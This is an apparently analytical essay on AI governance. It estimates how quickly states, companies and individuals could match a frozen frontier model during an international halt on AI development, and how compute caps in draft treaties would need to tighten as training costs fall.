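Reports about Astra's hardware allow a rough estimate of its training compute. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 processors. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. If each processor was a little over twice as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, the run used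 between 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, less than twice Grok 4's compute. This roughly agrees with an Epoch AI researcher's estimate, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take at least 200,000 H100s.

Some frontier models took much less than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. A reply in the thread points out that the statement covers *most* of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. backslashN calls the news really bad for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. In the formula, starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> shortens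 every wait by ln 5 / ln *r* years, which is about eight months if the requirement falls tenfold a year and a year and a half if it falls threefold.

The examples below use Grok 4's figure because it is the best documented. If the true frontier took less compute, the waits are shorter.

### Worked times

Sixteen H100s is the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. They cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they perform

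16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>

operations in a year. No model had passed even half that amount until 2017, when DeepMind published two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, that took over ten times as much compute as anything before them, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 took about 2,500 times as much as the sixteen chips can do in a year. At a tenfold yearly fall, the wait is ln 2,500 / ln 10 = 7.82 / 2.30, or 3.4 years.

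The table gives the same calculation for other actors. The largest run that Scher and colleagues would permit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would take about 80 H100s one year to complete. The row for a limited budget assumes price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year. If a frontier run costs what Infobae reports for Astra, that budget is $5 million to $10 million.

| Actor | Times too small | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× a year | Years at 60× a year |
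|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s for a year | 8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1% of the frontier run's cost | 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 500 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 16 H100s for a year | 2,500 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| One H100 for a year | 40,000 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The table gives the dates at which a training run with the latest methods would be big enough. The model arrives later, because the run takes time and the developer can't easily switch to better methods halfway through. Epoch AI uses this opportunity cost to estimate the longest training run that makes sense. In its simplest form, a developer with a fixed set of chips who wants the best model by a given date should wait, then train for the last 1 / ln *r* years before that date. That is eleven months at a threefold yearly fall, five at tenfold and three at sixtyfold. The owner of sixteen chips would then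 have a finished model after 8.1, 4.2 or 2.5 years, which is seven months to a year later than the table shows.

The factor by which the compute needed falls each year affects the wait far more than any other input. Raising it from 3 to 60 cuts the wait for an actor with sixteen chips by more than five years. The wait depends only on the logarithm of the other inputs, so large errors in them have small effects. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, having ten times as many chips saves exactly one year, and so does a frontier that took a tenth of the compute. Getting 20% utilisation instead of 40% adds less than four months. Hardware prices matter even less. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the actor with 1% of the frontier budget would wait 2.0 years instead of 1.7.

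Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, small actors are also closer to the frontier than they seem. An actor with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is only three years behind if the compute required falls tenfold each year. But an error in *r* changes the estimated delay by the same factor, and estimates of *r* still differ by more than a factor of ten.

### How well the formula fits past cases

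Developers have matched several frontier models with much less compute, which gives a rough check. The first case in the table compares costs, so it includes the hardware factor of 1.4, while the others compare training compute.

| Model matched | Follower | Saving | Formula at 3× (years) | Formula at 10× (years) | Actual wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Karpathy's nanochat, 2026 | 600-fold | 4.5 | 2.4 | about 7 |
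| GPT-4, March 2023 | Small models, July 2025 | about 150-fold | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 86-fold | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 11-fold | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

GPT-4 is the most useful case because its capabilities have had the most time to spread. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which comes to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. Rival developers with large budgets took about a year to catch up. On the capability scale in Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60, while Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 1.40. The first of the paper's listed notable models to pass GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, which scores 1.67.

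Small models took longer to match GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index that Scher used for MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress. By July 2025, a version of EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, had passed 25 with only 1.2 billion parameters. Scher's trend line for the compute needed to score at least 20 falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150 over the 28 months between the two models. That puts the compute needed for GPT-4's score at around 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about eight months.

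So the compute in the sixteen-chip example was enough to match GPT-4's benchmark score a little over two years after GPT-4's release. This fits a tenfold yearly fall well, but it is a weak test because the same models were used to estimate *r*. Part of small reasoning models' scores also comes from the extra compute they use for each answer. In addition, LG is a large company and had plenty of stronger models to learn from.

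The formula was too slow for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Part of the reason is that it treats the frontier developer's own run as the least compute that could have done the job. xAI probably used much more than it needed for Grok 4, perhaps eight times as much if GPT-5 is a fair comparison. If the leader used *w* times the necessary amount, the wait becomes

*t* = ln(*F* / (*w* · *A*)) / ln *r*

With *w* = 8, the wait until sixteen H100s are enough to reach the frontier drops from 3.4 years to 2.5 if the compute required falls tenfold a year, and from 7.1 years to about 5.2 if it falls threefold. The frontier model could easily be wasteful when a halt begins, since developers racing each other often use extra compute to save time.

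Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5 within five months of its release, and waste at xAI can't explain how it came so close. The compute estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by a large factor, and Moonshot, which developed Kimi, may have used distillation. Moonshot was also working on its own methods before OpenAI released GPT-5. Other developers would likewise have work in progress when a halt began, and some might match the frontier within months.

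The leading developers are the fastest to match their own models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* lists cases from 2024 in which a company's mid-sized model equalled or beat its previous largest one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks about three months after Opus came out, at a fifth of the price per token. According to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in the article, Anthropic achieved this partly by training Sonnet on data from a larger model that it never released. If so, making Sonnet took more compute than its own training run used.

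GPT-2 is the only case in which the follower was an individual, and the actual wait of seven years was longer than the formula gives. But seven years is an upper limit, because nobody was trying to reproduce GPT-2 for $73 as early as possible. Karpathy could presumably have done it somewhat sooner.

### States, companies and individuals

Many states could repeat a frontier run without waiting for better methods if they could get the chips. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about 40,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About 18% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. That share of the 2025 stock is around 3.6 million H100-equivalents, ninety times what the run needs. A government outside a halt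 would have to buy or seize some of these chips, hire people who can manage a run of that size, and assemble the data. The formula gives a wait of zero for such a government, so any delay would come from those tasks. Scher and colleagues allow a couple of years for the next closest actor after China, which seems plausible on this basis.

Large companies are nearly as close. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Extrapolating from earlier growth, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A company able to train one of these has at least a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls tenfold each year, the company could do so within about eight months. The number of companies is much smaller than the number of models, because one company often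 trains several. Most of these companies are in countries that a halt would have to include anyway.

By the formula, a small company with $5 million to $10 million would wait 1.7 years, but recent models suggest that this is too long. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 after five months, using about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at 40% utilization performs 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, so at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, a run of that size costs about $8 million. An ordinary technology start-up could therefore already afford the computing for the final run. Unlike an ordinary start-up, however, DeepSeek had experienced researchers, its own cluster, and a series of earlier models it had trained.

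An individual with one H100 would take between 2.6 and 9.6 years to reach the stopped frontier. Renting would be slightly quicker than owning, because the renter can move to newer chips. For $30,000, roughly the price of one H100, a person can rent one for about 11,000 hours, enough for 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If the compute needed for training falls tenfold a year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the renter catches up after 3.9 years and the owner after 4.6. Few individuals would train their own model, since they can download an open-weight one that is only months behind the frontier. Training from scratch matters mainly if the best models were closed at the start of a halt and stayed closed.

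### What would make the wait longer

The formula compares final training runs, but a developer also uses compute on experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run, at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would cost around $100 million at typical rents, or a little over 1% of the 2025 figure. A follower could put a larger share into its final run, because OpenAI was developing several other models with the same money and a follower can skip most, though not all, of the experiments that failed. If it could put only a tenth of its compute into that run, its shortfall would be ten times larger and its wait a year longer at a tenfold yearly fall, or 2.1 years longer at a threefold one.

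The need for skilled staff is harder to put into a formula. It probably falls as compute requirements fall, because much of the difficulty of a frontier run lies in keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, while sixteen H100s fit in two servers. But someone still has to know the latest methods well enough to use them. If developers keep those methods secret, compute requirements fall only for those who know them, and a small actor's *r* could be much lower than the world's. The same is true if the actor can't get the private data behind some of the measured savings.

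The formula also assumes that the requirement keeps falling at the same rate however small it gets. That would be wrong if many gains depend on scale, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether they do. Suppose the requirement for matching Grok 4 falls tenfold a year for two years, until it is 100 times lower, and threefold a year after that. The actor with 5,000 chips isn't affected. The owner of sixteen chips waits 4.9 years instead of 3.4, and the owner of one chip waits 7.5 instead of 4.6. These rates are only an illustration, but any slowdown of this kind delays the smallest actors most, because they need the largest savings.

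### Whether compute can fall without limit

The computation required to train a model at the stopped frontier cannot fall forever, because training any model takes some computation. If the minimum were more than a small actor could obtain, that actor would never catch up.

An interactive forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 includes such a limit, capping the total improvement in algorithms at a multiple of their 2023 efficiency. The median cap is about 5.2 powers of ten, or 160,000-fold, with an 80% interval from 2.2 to 12 powers of ten. If methods improved tenfold a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2026, they have used up 3.5 of the 5.2 powers of ten, leaving only about a 50-fold improvement, and the owner of sixteen H100s could never close a 2,500-fold gap. If methods improved only threefold a year, about 3,400-fold remains, which is just enough to close it.

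If the cap is fixed, fast progress in the past is a reason to expect less in the future. But the cap came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, not from a measurement or a theory of what algorithms can do. People who now believe in tenfold yearly progress would probably set it higher.

The human brain offers another way to estimate the floor. In an earlier study, Joe Carlsmith estimated that the brain's computing power is equivalent to about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough to match it. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so everything they have learned would have taken 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Matthew Barnett uses the middle figure, 10<sup>24</sup>, in his argument against an indefinite pause.

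If the estimate is right, some method can reach human ability with that much computation, but a better method might need less, so the estimate isn't strictly a floor. Treating it as one requires assuming that engineers are unlikely to do much better than brains, which evolution has had a very long time to make efficient. That assumption is reasonable for abilities on which survival depended, but much less so for mathematics or programming. The estimate is also too low in one respect, because it counts only one lifetime and leaves out whatever computation evolution took to shape the structure of a newborn's brain. Nobody knows how to usefully convert evolution's contribution into training compute.

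The range is also too wide to say which actors a floor would keep out. If matching the stopped frontier could never take less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it would always require at least about 8,000 H100s running for a year, and those enforcing a halt would only have to monitor large clusters. If the floor were 10<sup>24</sup>, sixteen H100s would need five years for one run, so a small group would want about eighty, which could finish in a year. At 10<sup>22</sup>, a single H100 could do it in under ten months.

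## Whether costs would keep falling during a halt

The catch-up times above assume that costs keep falling at past rates, which researchers measured while AI developers were gaining chips, staff and money every year. A halt would end much of that growth. Investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres, and some researchers would move to other work. But a cap on training compute would leave better methods and data as the only legal way to build a better model, so the researchers who stayed would have more reason to look for them. How much progress would slow depends on what it takes to discover a new method.

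### Inventions that took little compute

The best evidence that discoveries would continue is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett. He listed 36 pre-training methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. For each method, he added up the compute used for all the models trained for the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of them researchers could have developed under various caps.

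About half would have been possible under either of two very tight caps. One limits total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, and the other limits hardware to eight H100s, half of what Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Even the Transformer would have fit easily within both caps. Its inventors used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

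Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so they can be shown to work without training a whole model. They can still require a lot of hardware, though. ZeRO, which divides a large model's memory among many processors, took almost no operations to develop, but its developers tested it on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A cap on operations would have allowed that work, but a cap of eight H100s would have prevented it unless they had found a smaller test.

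Barnett thinks his count may exaggerate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. They could run their machines for longer and give up sooner on experiments that were going badly. They might also turn to methods that take little compute to develop and work well in small training runs, which are the methods a small actor would most want. DeepSeek may be an example. It invented five of the 17 methods catalogued for its own model while it was short of chips, although developers tend to cite their own work.

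Because of other gaps, the data understate the compute that discovery took. The count covers only the experiments that researchers published with a successful method. It leaves out their failed attempts, and often the later tests that showed the method still worked in a large model. It also leaves out all post-training work and the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose developers work at the largest scale. If researchers could develop only half of the methods, progress would not necessarily run at half the speed, because some methods save far more compute than others, and many build on earlier ones, so losing one can mean losing several.

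The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Excluding the nine methods that took almost none, it rose by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continued, developing a typical new method in 2028 would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or sixteen H100s running for five years.

This growth has two possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easy ideas, so that each new one takes more experiments. In that case, holding compute at its present level during a halt would slow discovery more every year. Or researchers may run bigger experiments because they have bigger machines, and could make do with less compute if they had to. Barnett found that the papers with the most hardware also used the most operations, which suggests the second cause contributes, but his data aren't enough to separate the two.

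### Why discovery may depend on plentiful compute

The experiments in a finished paper are a poor guide to what it took to find the idea. Readers raised this objection to *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 essay which argued that methods were improving faster than training runs were growing. One reader said that DeepMind had tried about 17 configurations of AlphaGo, its Go program, before one worked. If each had cost twice as much, the team might never have run the experiment.

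Another reader argued more generally that studies like Hernandez and Brown's measure how much compute a newer method saves, but can't show whether anyone would have found that method if computing had not become cheaper. The reader thought most of the inventions would not have happened. Researchers short of compute would have spent their time on small manual adjustments of no lasting value, or skipped the trial and error that papers don't mention, and they would have tested their good ideas at too small a scale for anyone to notice.

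The same reader found it absurd to suppose that progress would merely have halved in speed if graphics processors had stopped improving in 2011, when a leading card had 3 gigabytes of memory. On that assumption, researchers in 2023 would have been about where they actually were in 2017, with a Go program beating every professional, and they would later have trained GPT-4 on a fleet of 2011 cards. The reader added that if small experiments were enough, deep learning should have taken off long before graduate students could afford fast graphics processors.

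I find it hard to fault this as an account of the past, but it carries over to a halt only in part.

The thought experiment limits researchers to 2011 hardware, whereas a halt beginning now would leave them with tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Another participant in the discussion noted that improving methods takes many small runs, and the limits people usually propose would block only the big ones. Restrictions that made all computing scarcer or more expensive would also affect the small runs.

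Results from small training runs don't always hold in larger ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small runs can also miss methods that work in larger models. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, yet it became very important for models of GPT-4's size. A halt would prevent the large tests that reveal both problems. This matters most for anyone trying to surpass the best models from before the halt. Someone trying to match those models with a hundredth of the compute needs methods that work at that smaller scale, and can test them there.

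### A model in which compute drives everything

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the dependence on compute into equations. They wanted to predict the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves as follows:

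d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*<sup>1−φ</sup> · *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and φ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If *E* grows at a constant rate for long enough, *S* settles into growing at λ/φ times that rate. If training compute grows in step with experiment compute, halving the growth rate of both also halves the growth rates of *S* and the time horizon.

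Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in size. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat in the largest models. This supports the assumed link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption that matters for a halt, which is that experiments are the bottleneck in discovery. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did the number of researchers, so the trend alone can't show whether compute or researchers drove the growth in time horizons. In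 an appendix, they add researchers to the equation and find that the result stays the same if staff and compute slow down together. They consider such a joint slowdown plausible, and it would be more plausible in a halt.

### The AI Futures Model calculation

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out a more detailed model in which both compute and labour drive discovery. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In 2026, during an online debate about a proposed ban on new data centres, one of the model's developers calculated what would happen if experiment and training compute stopped growing.

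| Compute growth ends | Automated coder arrives | Wait from that date | Wait if growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | | |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | about 12 years | about 3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The developer then explained the 2027 result with a simpler calculation:

1. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times. Research effort here means how fast researchers would improve methods if new ideas stayed equally hard to find.
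2. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the developer expects that to slow to twofold by 2030. This raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year.
3. A hundred times as many programmers would only double research effort. The developer rounds this up to a factor of 3 to allow for other kinds of research work. Staff numbers have been doubling each year and may slow to growth of 1.5 times, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year.
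4. Taking 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, compute accounts for ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15), or about 70%, of the growth in effort. If compute stops growing, the other 30% remains.
5. The rate of software progress (better methods and data) therefore drifts down towards 30% of what it would have been. Nothing changes on the first day, because researchers still have all the chips they had the day before. They only lose the extra chips they would have received later. Over the first 12 years, software progress averages about half its normal speed.
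6. Overall progress also comes from larger training runs, which contribute roughly as much as software. That contribution disappears and software progress continues at half speed, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed.

The gradual onset also explains why stopping in 2029 delays the automated coder so little. By then, developers would have had two more years of growing compute, and the automated coder would be only 1.2 years away, so it would arrive before the missing chips made much difference. Stopping in 2029 would still slow later progress. In the model, superintelligence arrives 1.3 years after the automated coder if compute growth continues, about four years after it if growth ends in 2029, and well over five if growth ends in 2027.

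These dates are less certain than they look. The figure of 2.5 in the first step came from interviews and surveys of AI researchers, who were giving informed opinions about a situation few of them have experienced. The default date of 2030 is also later than the AI Futures Project's own forecast in 2026, when it reported that its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the default date were earlier, stopping at the start of 2027 would come closer to the milestone and would probably delay it by well under nine years.

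The factor of 2 slowdown in software progress is the one that matters for an actor trying to match the AI capabilities reached before the halt. The factor of 4 also includes the loss of bigger training runs, which such an actor was not relying on.

### What a slower rate does to the wait

The catch-up formula gives a wait of 3.4 years for the owner of sixteen H100s to match Grok 4 if the compute needed falls tenfold a year. If it falls half as fast on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) a year, the wait doubles to 6.8 years.

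A sudden halving is only an approximation, since the slowdown would build up over time. The equation from Whitfill and colleagues can describe this if research effort, from both compute and labour, takes the place of *E*<sup>λ</sup>. When effort stops growing, the rate of progress after *t* years is

*g*(*t*) = *g*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *kt*)

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is the logarithm of the yearly factor before the halt and *k* is the rate at which research effort was growing. The midpoints in the AI Futures calculation give *k* = ln 1.4 + ln 1.15 = 0.48, so the rate halves after about two years and keeps declining. The last two rows of the table use this approach, and the third lets labour go on growing at its earlier rate.

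| After the halt begins | Wait in years, if the fall was 10× a year | Wait in years, if the fall was 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues as before | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| The logarithm of the rate halves at once | 6.8 | 14 |
| Compute stops growing, staff keeps growing | 5.6 | 16 |
| Compute and staff both stop growing | 8.5 | 60 |

The figure of 60 years comes from how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the same growth in effort produced a threefold fall each year instead of a tenfold one, each improvement must have made the next one considerably harder, so progress slows much faster once effort stops growing. Sixty years is far longer than any period the equation has been fitted to, so it's better to read it as "a very long time" than as a forecast. But uncertainty about the past rate matters even more under a halt, because someone who believes the low estimates of catch-up progress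 should also expect a halt to slow it more.

If research effort stays constant over time, the wait is inversely proportional to the level of effort. Cutting experiment compute by 90% would reduce effort by a factor of 2.5 and lengthen the 8.5-year wait to about 21 years. Doubling research effort would shorten the 8.5-year wait to a little over four years.

These figures treat all savings as products of the same research process, but some savings would not slow down in this way. Followers can adopt published methods they have not yet tried and can train on answers from existing models. Costs might therefore fall about as fast in the first year or two of a halt as they did before it, even if the decline later slowed greatly.

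### Existing AI systems as researchers

If research stayed legal, existing AI systems could add to the research labour by writing code, designing small experiments and analysing the results. A company's research labour could then grow quickly while its human staff stayed the same or shrank.

How much AI researchers would help depends on whether labour or experiments are in short supply. In the AI Futures Model, even an unlimited supply of programmers would raise research effort only about 15 times, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. The 90% interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to about 200. If compute and human staff stopped growing and AI systems immediately doubled research effort, the owner of sixteen H100s would wait 4.2 years instead of 8.5. At 15 times the effort, the wait would be about seven months, far shorter than with no halt and no AI researchers. No company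 could add that much labour overnight, and the AI copies would take up chips that it could otherwise use for experiments. Still, a ceiling near the top of the interval would wipe out the slowdown, while one near the bottom would leave much of it in place.

A company's figures for the share of its code or research produced by AI systems measure labour, which can grow enormously without speeding up discovery if researchers are short of chips. These figures therefore can't show whether costs would keep falling during a halt. A more useful test would be to give an AI system a small, fixed amount of compute, ask it to find a method that cuts the cost of training, and then check that method in a larger run.

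Researchers who study whether automated AI research would speed itself up face the same uncertainty, which they describe with a number called the returns to software research. If doubling all the research effort ever spent doubles algorithmic efficiency, the returns are 1. If the returns are above 1, each improvement in AI researchers produces more than enough progress to bring about the next, and the process accelerates. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks most are biased downward because they assume the compute needed falls only threefold a year. He also thinks the estimates are biased upward because they credit research with efficiency gains that came from larger training runs. He expects shortages of compute to slow progress substantially, but gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year once AI research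 is automated.

A halt would weaken this feedback loop, in which, on the usual account, AI systems that do AI research build more capable successors. If people obeyed the halt, the models doing the research could become cheaper and more numerous, but no more capable than the best ones at the start. Much would therefore depend on what those models could already do. If they could make discoveries largely by themselves, they could keep doing research during the halt, whereas an earlier halt would leave mainly good programming assistants.

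Some kinds of improvement also take few experiments. Existing models can write practice problems, check answers and build the simulated tasks on which developers train new models. Ho suggests that a shortage of training compute might limit progress from better data less than progress from new methods, though he doesn't know how far this could go. People can also improve the software around a model, such as the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and the programs that check its work. Testing these changes only requires running a model, which takes orders of magnitude less compute than training a frontier model. The changes can make a weaker model good enough for a task that used to need a stronger one, though they don't reduce the compute needed to train a given model.

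If a halt begins soon and leaves research legal, a reasonable central guess is that over the first several years costs would fall about half as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold yearly fall would become about threefold. This estimate relies heavily on AI researchers' opinions about how much they need experiments, and it assumes that AI systems do not take over much of the research. If they could, a planner should allow for costs falling as fast as before, or faster.

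## Limits on chips and on the size of training runs

If costs keep falling during a halt, even at half their old pace, the rules that enforce it have to get stricter over time. Most proposals rely on a compute cap, a legal limit on the training compute of a single run or on the hardware someone may hold without supervision. A cap is fairly easy to define and check, but the same cap will allow a more capable model next year than it does this year.

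### How a cap works

Governments would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody knows that until the model has been trained, when it may already be dangerous. A developer can calculate training compute beforehand. At about six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens of training text takes 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. Outsiders can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives these reasons for basing limits on training compute, and adds that compute tracks cost.

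Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. This works well in ordinary regulation, where a badly chosen threshold means some extra paperwork. A mistake is more serious in a halt, where the threshold determines which training runs are banned.

Suppose the cap is *C* and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken *C* · *r*<sup>*t*</sup> operations at the start. With a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a tenfold yearly fall, a legal run could match Grok 4 after 2.7 years and pass it soon afterwards, without anyone breaking the law. To hold capability still, the cap has to fall at the same rate as the requirement:

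*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

The regulator therefore needs to know *r*, and published estimates range from 3 to 60. If *r* is actually 10 and the regulator lowers the cap only threefold a year, legal runs still improve each year as much as if their compute had grown 3.3 times. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 400.

### From a falling ceiling to a treaty

In a 2023 essay in TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large clusters and impose a falling ceiling on training compute, but he did not suggest any numbers.

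The draft treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) bans AI systems that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to develop and requires states to regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, because Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less computing over time. *Taking control* (2023) also proposes yearly meetings, but has the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps first.

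If the computing power needed to train a system with a given capability falls tenfold a year, and the states review the cap only once a year, a cap that is right when it is set will be ten times too high by the next review. The states could instead set each year's cap at the level they expect to need at the end of the year, but they would have to agree on a forecast.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues chose the same limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as Miotti's 2023 draft, but by then developers could train much more capable models within it. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, twenty times Miotti's limit, and his draft would have banned people from using it as well as from training another. By mid-2025, on Scher's trend line for catch-up progress, about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP was enough to match GPT-4's test scores. A developer could therefore have trained a better model than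 GPT-4 without exceeding the 2025 limit.

### The numbers in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | only with approval and monitoring |
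| Training a new model | below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | free |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement | above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | above 16 H100-equivalents | only in monitored facilities |

The ban starts slightly below the compute used for some strong open-weight models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI doesn't consider those models dangerous. It set the limit below them because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and because methods would improve during the one to two years it guesses would pass before the agreement took effect. But the limit is only a factor of three below DeepSeek-V3. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a run at the limit could match that model after a year. If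 it fell tenfold a year, that would take six months.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many are open-weight, so Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using them. They think preventing large modifications is feasible, so they set a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training. I suspect this limit would come under pressure first, because improving an open-weight model is much cheaper than training a new one.

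Very few individuals own sixteen H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At the same speed, it would reach the limit for further training in 73 days. These times assume the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which makes the cluster about two and a half times as fast as in the catch-up calculations above.

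Medium-sized runs need approval as well as monitoring. Before a run starts, the developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and estimate how much compute the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, at the site. They also check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. During training, officials can demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

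The approved list is meant to deal with falling costs without lowering the cap. If monitored runs may use only methods that existed before the agreement, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce roughly the same capability in the tenth year as in the first. New methods would then help only people who train below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where nobody checks, or on chips that inspectors haven't found.

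MIRI admits that this involves two gambles. One is that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. The other is that 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP isn't enough even with methods that people develop illegally afterwards. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with the newest methods would match one of 10<sup>24</sup> with the old ones after two years. If it fell threefold each year, this would take just over four years. The draft therefore also bans most research that would make training more efficient. If that ban failed, the approved list would hold back only those who obeyed it.

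### Who could change the limits

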